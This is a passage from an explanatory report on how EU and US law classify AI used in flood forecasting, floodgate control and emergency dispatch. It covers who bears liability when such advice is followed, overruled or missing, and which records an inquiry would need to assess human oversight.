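| Predicts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
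| Models wildfire spread or identifies flood-prone regions, with no link to dispatch | Outside the list |
| Interprets flood risk in advance to help a commander prioritise crews and equipment | On the list but exempt |
| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | High-risk |
| Links live water levels to lock management for road traffic | High-risk |

Copenhagen's alerts would clearly be high-risk. The simple score that researchers in Wales plan to show beside each call would probably be high-risk too if a service in the EU used it, because ranking calls means setting priorities, even when the program recommends nothing.

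The wildfire and flood examples are hard to reconcile. Both programs help position crews before they are needed, and in both a person decides. The European Commission exempts the flood program partly because analysts and a commander will confirm its assessment, although under its own guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. The best explanation is that the flood program supplies background while the wildfire program proposes an allocation. A developer could remove that difference by adding one sentence to the flood program's screen that proposes where to send crews.

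The examples may also change, because the guidelines are still a draft. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026).

### Flood forecasts and floodgates

A public forecast such as Google's Flood Hub would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because it doesn't decide where to send emergency crews. But if a county used a similar model to choose where to send rescue boats, it would change the model's purpose and make it a high-risk system, and under Article 25 the county would take on the provider's duties. The European Commission would treat a forecasting program and a dispatch program as one system if their joint output influenced the decision, so splitting the work between two companies doesn't avoid the rules.

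It is harder to say whether a program that recommends phone alerts is high-risk. The draft includes organisations that carry out evacuations among possible emergency services, but an alert doesn't dispatch a crew. A program that advises sending firefighters to Paiporta would therefore be high-risk, but one that advises telling everyone there to go upstairs might not be, even if the alert would save more lives.

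Most of the gates in the earlier cases would fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That describes Townsville's gates and probably Rotterdam's computer. Replacing that computer with a trained model might still not bring the barrier under the high-risk rules, because in the draft "supply of water" means drinking water and waste water, "road traffic" excludes waterways, and a system counts only if the country has formally identified its operator as critical.

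A dam that stores drinking water is the most likely to qualify. Even there, the AI has to prevent harm by directly protecting the infrastructure. An AI that opened the gates to stop the dam from failing could meet that test, but one that opened them to protect houses downstream from flooding might not. The Wivenhoe manual gave the engineers both aims, depending on the predicted lake level.

Advice to a gate crew is even further from what the draft means by a safety component. The European Commission does not consider a program high-risk if it warns electricity operators of an outage and leaves them to act. Yet it classes one program that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not another that detects anomalies for an operator to check. A developer of a similar program for a dam would struggle to tell which example applied.

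AI in gate machinery might instead count as high-risk through product law. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that an AI component of a regulated product can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker says it is for. This route generally applies only when the product needs an independent safety assessment.

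The EU postponed all these duties in July 2026, days before those for stand-alone systems were due to begin. It published the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 24 July, and the law took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, says the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

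The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installed a call-classifying program in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the rules applied.

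### Claims for compensation

A company that breaks the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. But the Act gives flooded residents no right to compensation. They would have to sue under other laws, where a breach of the Act might help prove their case.

The revised Product Liability Directive strengthens claims against developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind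 of harm, so a developer that ignored Article 14 could face this presumption.

Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A family could claim for damage to its house, but a port could not claim for a day's lost shipping. The directive's preamble also excludes information itself. The maker of a flood forecast could argue that it supplied only information, while residents would argue that the software behind the forecast was defective.

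The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it has since done so.

Victims of advisory-only systems lost less than this suggests, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm from a human decision when the AI had only given advice. It reasoned that a court could trace such harm to a person in the usual way. A court can do that, but it would also have to decide whether that person had any reasonable chance of seeing that the advice was wrong, which is harder.

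### Four ways it can go wrong

Good advice here means advice that was sound given what was known at the time, whether or not a flood followed. The table shows who could be liable for the resulting harm, though the details vary by country.

| Situation | Person on duty | Public body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | Unlikely | For careless execution, or to compensate people it chose to flood | Unlikely |
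| Bad advice followed | If the error was obvious | For poor data, training or staffing | If the product was defective |
| Good advice overruled | If the refusal was unreasonable | For its employee's unreasonable refusal | Rarely |
| No advice given | If they ignored other warnings | If it set the threshold badly or relied on the system alone | If a defect or a bad default setting kept the system silent |

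The public body usually pays for an employee's ordinary mistakes. In Spain, it may have to compensate people harmed by a public service even when nobody was at fault, unless the cause was an event beyond its control. After a record flood, it will almost certainly argue that this exception applies. If it does pay compensation, it can recover money from the official only for serious fault. Criminal charges, however, are brought against individuals, as in the Valencia inquiry.

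Following good advice can still cause harm. Suppose a crew opens a gate on sound advice, flooding five houses on the low road to save a town. By the standard the Court of Appeal used in the Brisbane case, the right choice isn't negligent even when the harm is foreseeable. The owners of the five houses might still have a claim against the public body. For instance, Dutch law provides compensation when a lawful public act puts a disproportionate burden on a few people. The body could also be negligent if it opened the gate without first warning the owners.

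The crew, the public body and the developer are most likely to all end up in court when the advice was bad. Suppose a jammed river gauge leads the program to recommend keeping the gate shut. The crew might be negligent in following the advice if residents were already ringing about water in the street, but much less so if it had one screen and five minutes to decide. The public body might be responsible if it owned the gauge and hadn't maintained it. The developer's liability would depend on whether people were entitled to expect the software to recognise an implausible reading. One wrong forecast wouldn't prove a defect, since even an excellent model will sometimes be wrong.

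If the product was defective, the developer can't reduce what it owes the victims by showing that the crew should have caught the error. It would have to pay them and then try to recover a share from the public body. A contract clause requiring a human to check every recommendation doesn't remove this liability, although clear warnings can affect how much safety people were entitled to expect.

When a crew overrules good advice, the claimant normally has to show that the refusal was unreasonable and that accepting the advice would have prevented the harm. The Act protects the crew's ability to refuse advice but does not shield it from liability for refusing. A crew that checked a gauge and recorded "gauge faulty" as its reason has a reasonable defence even if it was mistaken. Victims might also blame the developer if the system gave so many false alarms that staff stopped heeding the true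 ones, but it is unclear whether a court would call the product defective for that reason.

A system can also give no advice because its threshold is too high. If closing a barrier is worthwhile above a 2% chance of flooding, a program that recommends closing only above 30% will miss every case in between. Article 14 lets the duty officer override the system's output, but here there is no output to override. Responsibility depends largely on who chose the 30%. If it was the developer's default, residents could argue that the product was defective. If the flood office had raised it from 2% to reduce false alarms, the office would be the more likely defendant.

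Product liability also affects where a developer would want to set the warning threshold. Under the directive, the developer may have to pay for deaths and ruined homes after a missed flood, but not for a port's losses after a false alarm. Its cheapest policy is therefore to warn far more often than the cost-loss rule would justify, at least until customers complain. If a flood comes after the crew ignored a warning, the developer can point to that warning, even if it was one of hundreds.

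### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to apply safeguards, including human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. Its examples include safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services. The memorandum doesn't bind a county such as Los Angeles.

Public bodies in the United States are often well protected from lawsuits. A 1928 statute shields the federal government from damages claims over floodwater, although the Supreme Court held in 2012 that temporary flooding from a federal dam can count as taking property, for which the government must pay. California protects public bodies and their employees from most claims for injuries caused in fighting fires.

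The protection has limits. In 2023, Washington State's Supreme Court allowed a couple to sue Seattle for negligence after a medical crew went to a nearby nursing home instead of the address the caller had given. Where the public body is immune, victims have more reason to sue the software company. They would sue under state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

### Blaming the nearest human

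In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

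For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. But Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one.

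An advisory-only system can still have this problem. A person makes every decision, but may have too little time, information or authority to decide well. Suppose a Copenhagen call-taker had ignored an alert and the patient had died. The log would record a correct warning and a failure to act on it. That record would look much less damning to someone who knew that more than four in five alerts were false.

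Ben Green reviews 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies let an agency justify using a faulty system by pointing to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wants agencies to show, before using a system, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

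The evidence from emergencies only partly supports Green's argument. The trauma clinicians and the people who followed the robot fit it, but the students who could check a gauge rejected most false alarms. Oversight seems to work better when people have something independent to check and time to check it. A gate crew may have these, but an official approving an alert at night may lack both.

One reply to Elish and Green is that a named decision-maker keeps power answerable to the public. A mayor can explain why she put one street ahead of another, and residents can question her, vote her out or take her to court, none of which they can do with a flood model. If the model decided alone, the responsible person would be whoever had approved its threshold, perhaps years earlier and in another department.

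This is a good reason to name someone, but not to name only the person on duty. An agency could also name the officials who bought the system, set its threshold and decided how many staff would watch it. A duty officer who accepts a bad recommendation at 3 a.m. would then not have to answer for someone else's decision to leave one person in charge of six rivers.

### Records that would settle the matter

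Each of these views calls for different records.

| View | What an inquiry has to establish | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A named person should answer | Who decided, and why | The recommendation, when someone opened it, the decision and the reason |
| The nearest human may be a crumple zone | How much control that person really had | Time available, other information on the screen, staffing, authority and past false alarms |
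| Oversight may not work at all | Whether people catch the system's errors | Tests with faulty advice, results of past overrides, and the approval to buy the system |

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough to prove oversight. It looks for a named reviewer, the authority that person has, what triggers an intervention, where the matter goes next, and a record of what happened. This evidence would satisfy the first row of the table and part of the second. The third row requires evidence from before the emergency, because how often a crew catches bad advice can't be measured from a single flood.

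The log also has to include the forecasts that produced no recommendation. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the program estimated the chance of a flood at 29%, just under its threshold, or at zero. A missed flood would suggest a problem with the threshold in the first case and with the model in the second.

The six-month minimum is far too short for keeping any of these records. Under the Product Liability Directive, victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the trial judge in the Brisbane case ruled almost nine years after the flood. The minimum also applies only to logs under the deployer's control. If the records are on the developer's servers, a flood office needs a contract that gives it a complete copy, since the developer may be on the other side of the case.
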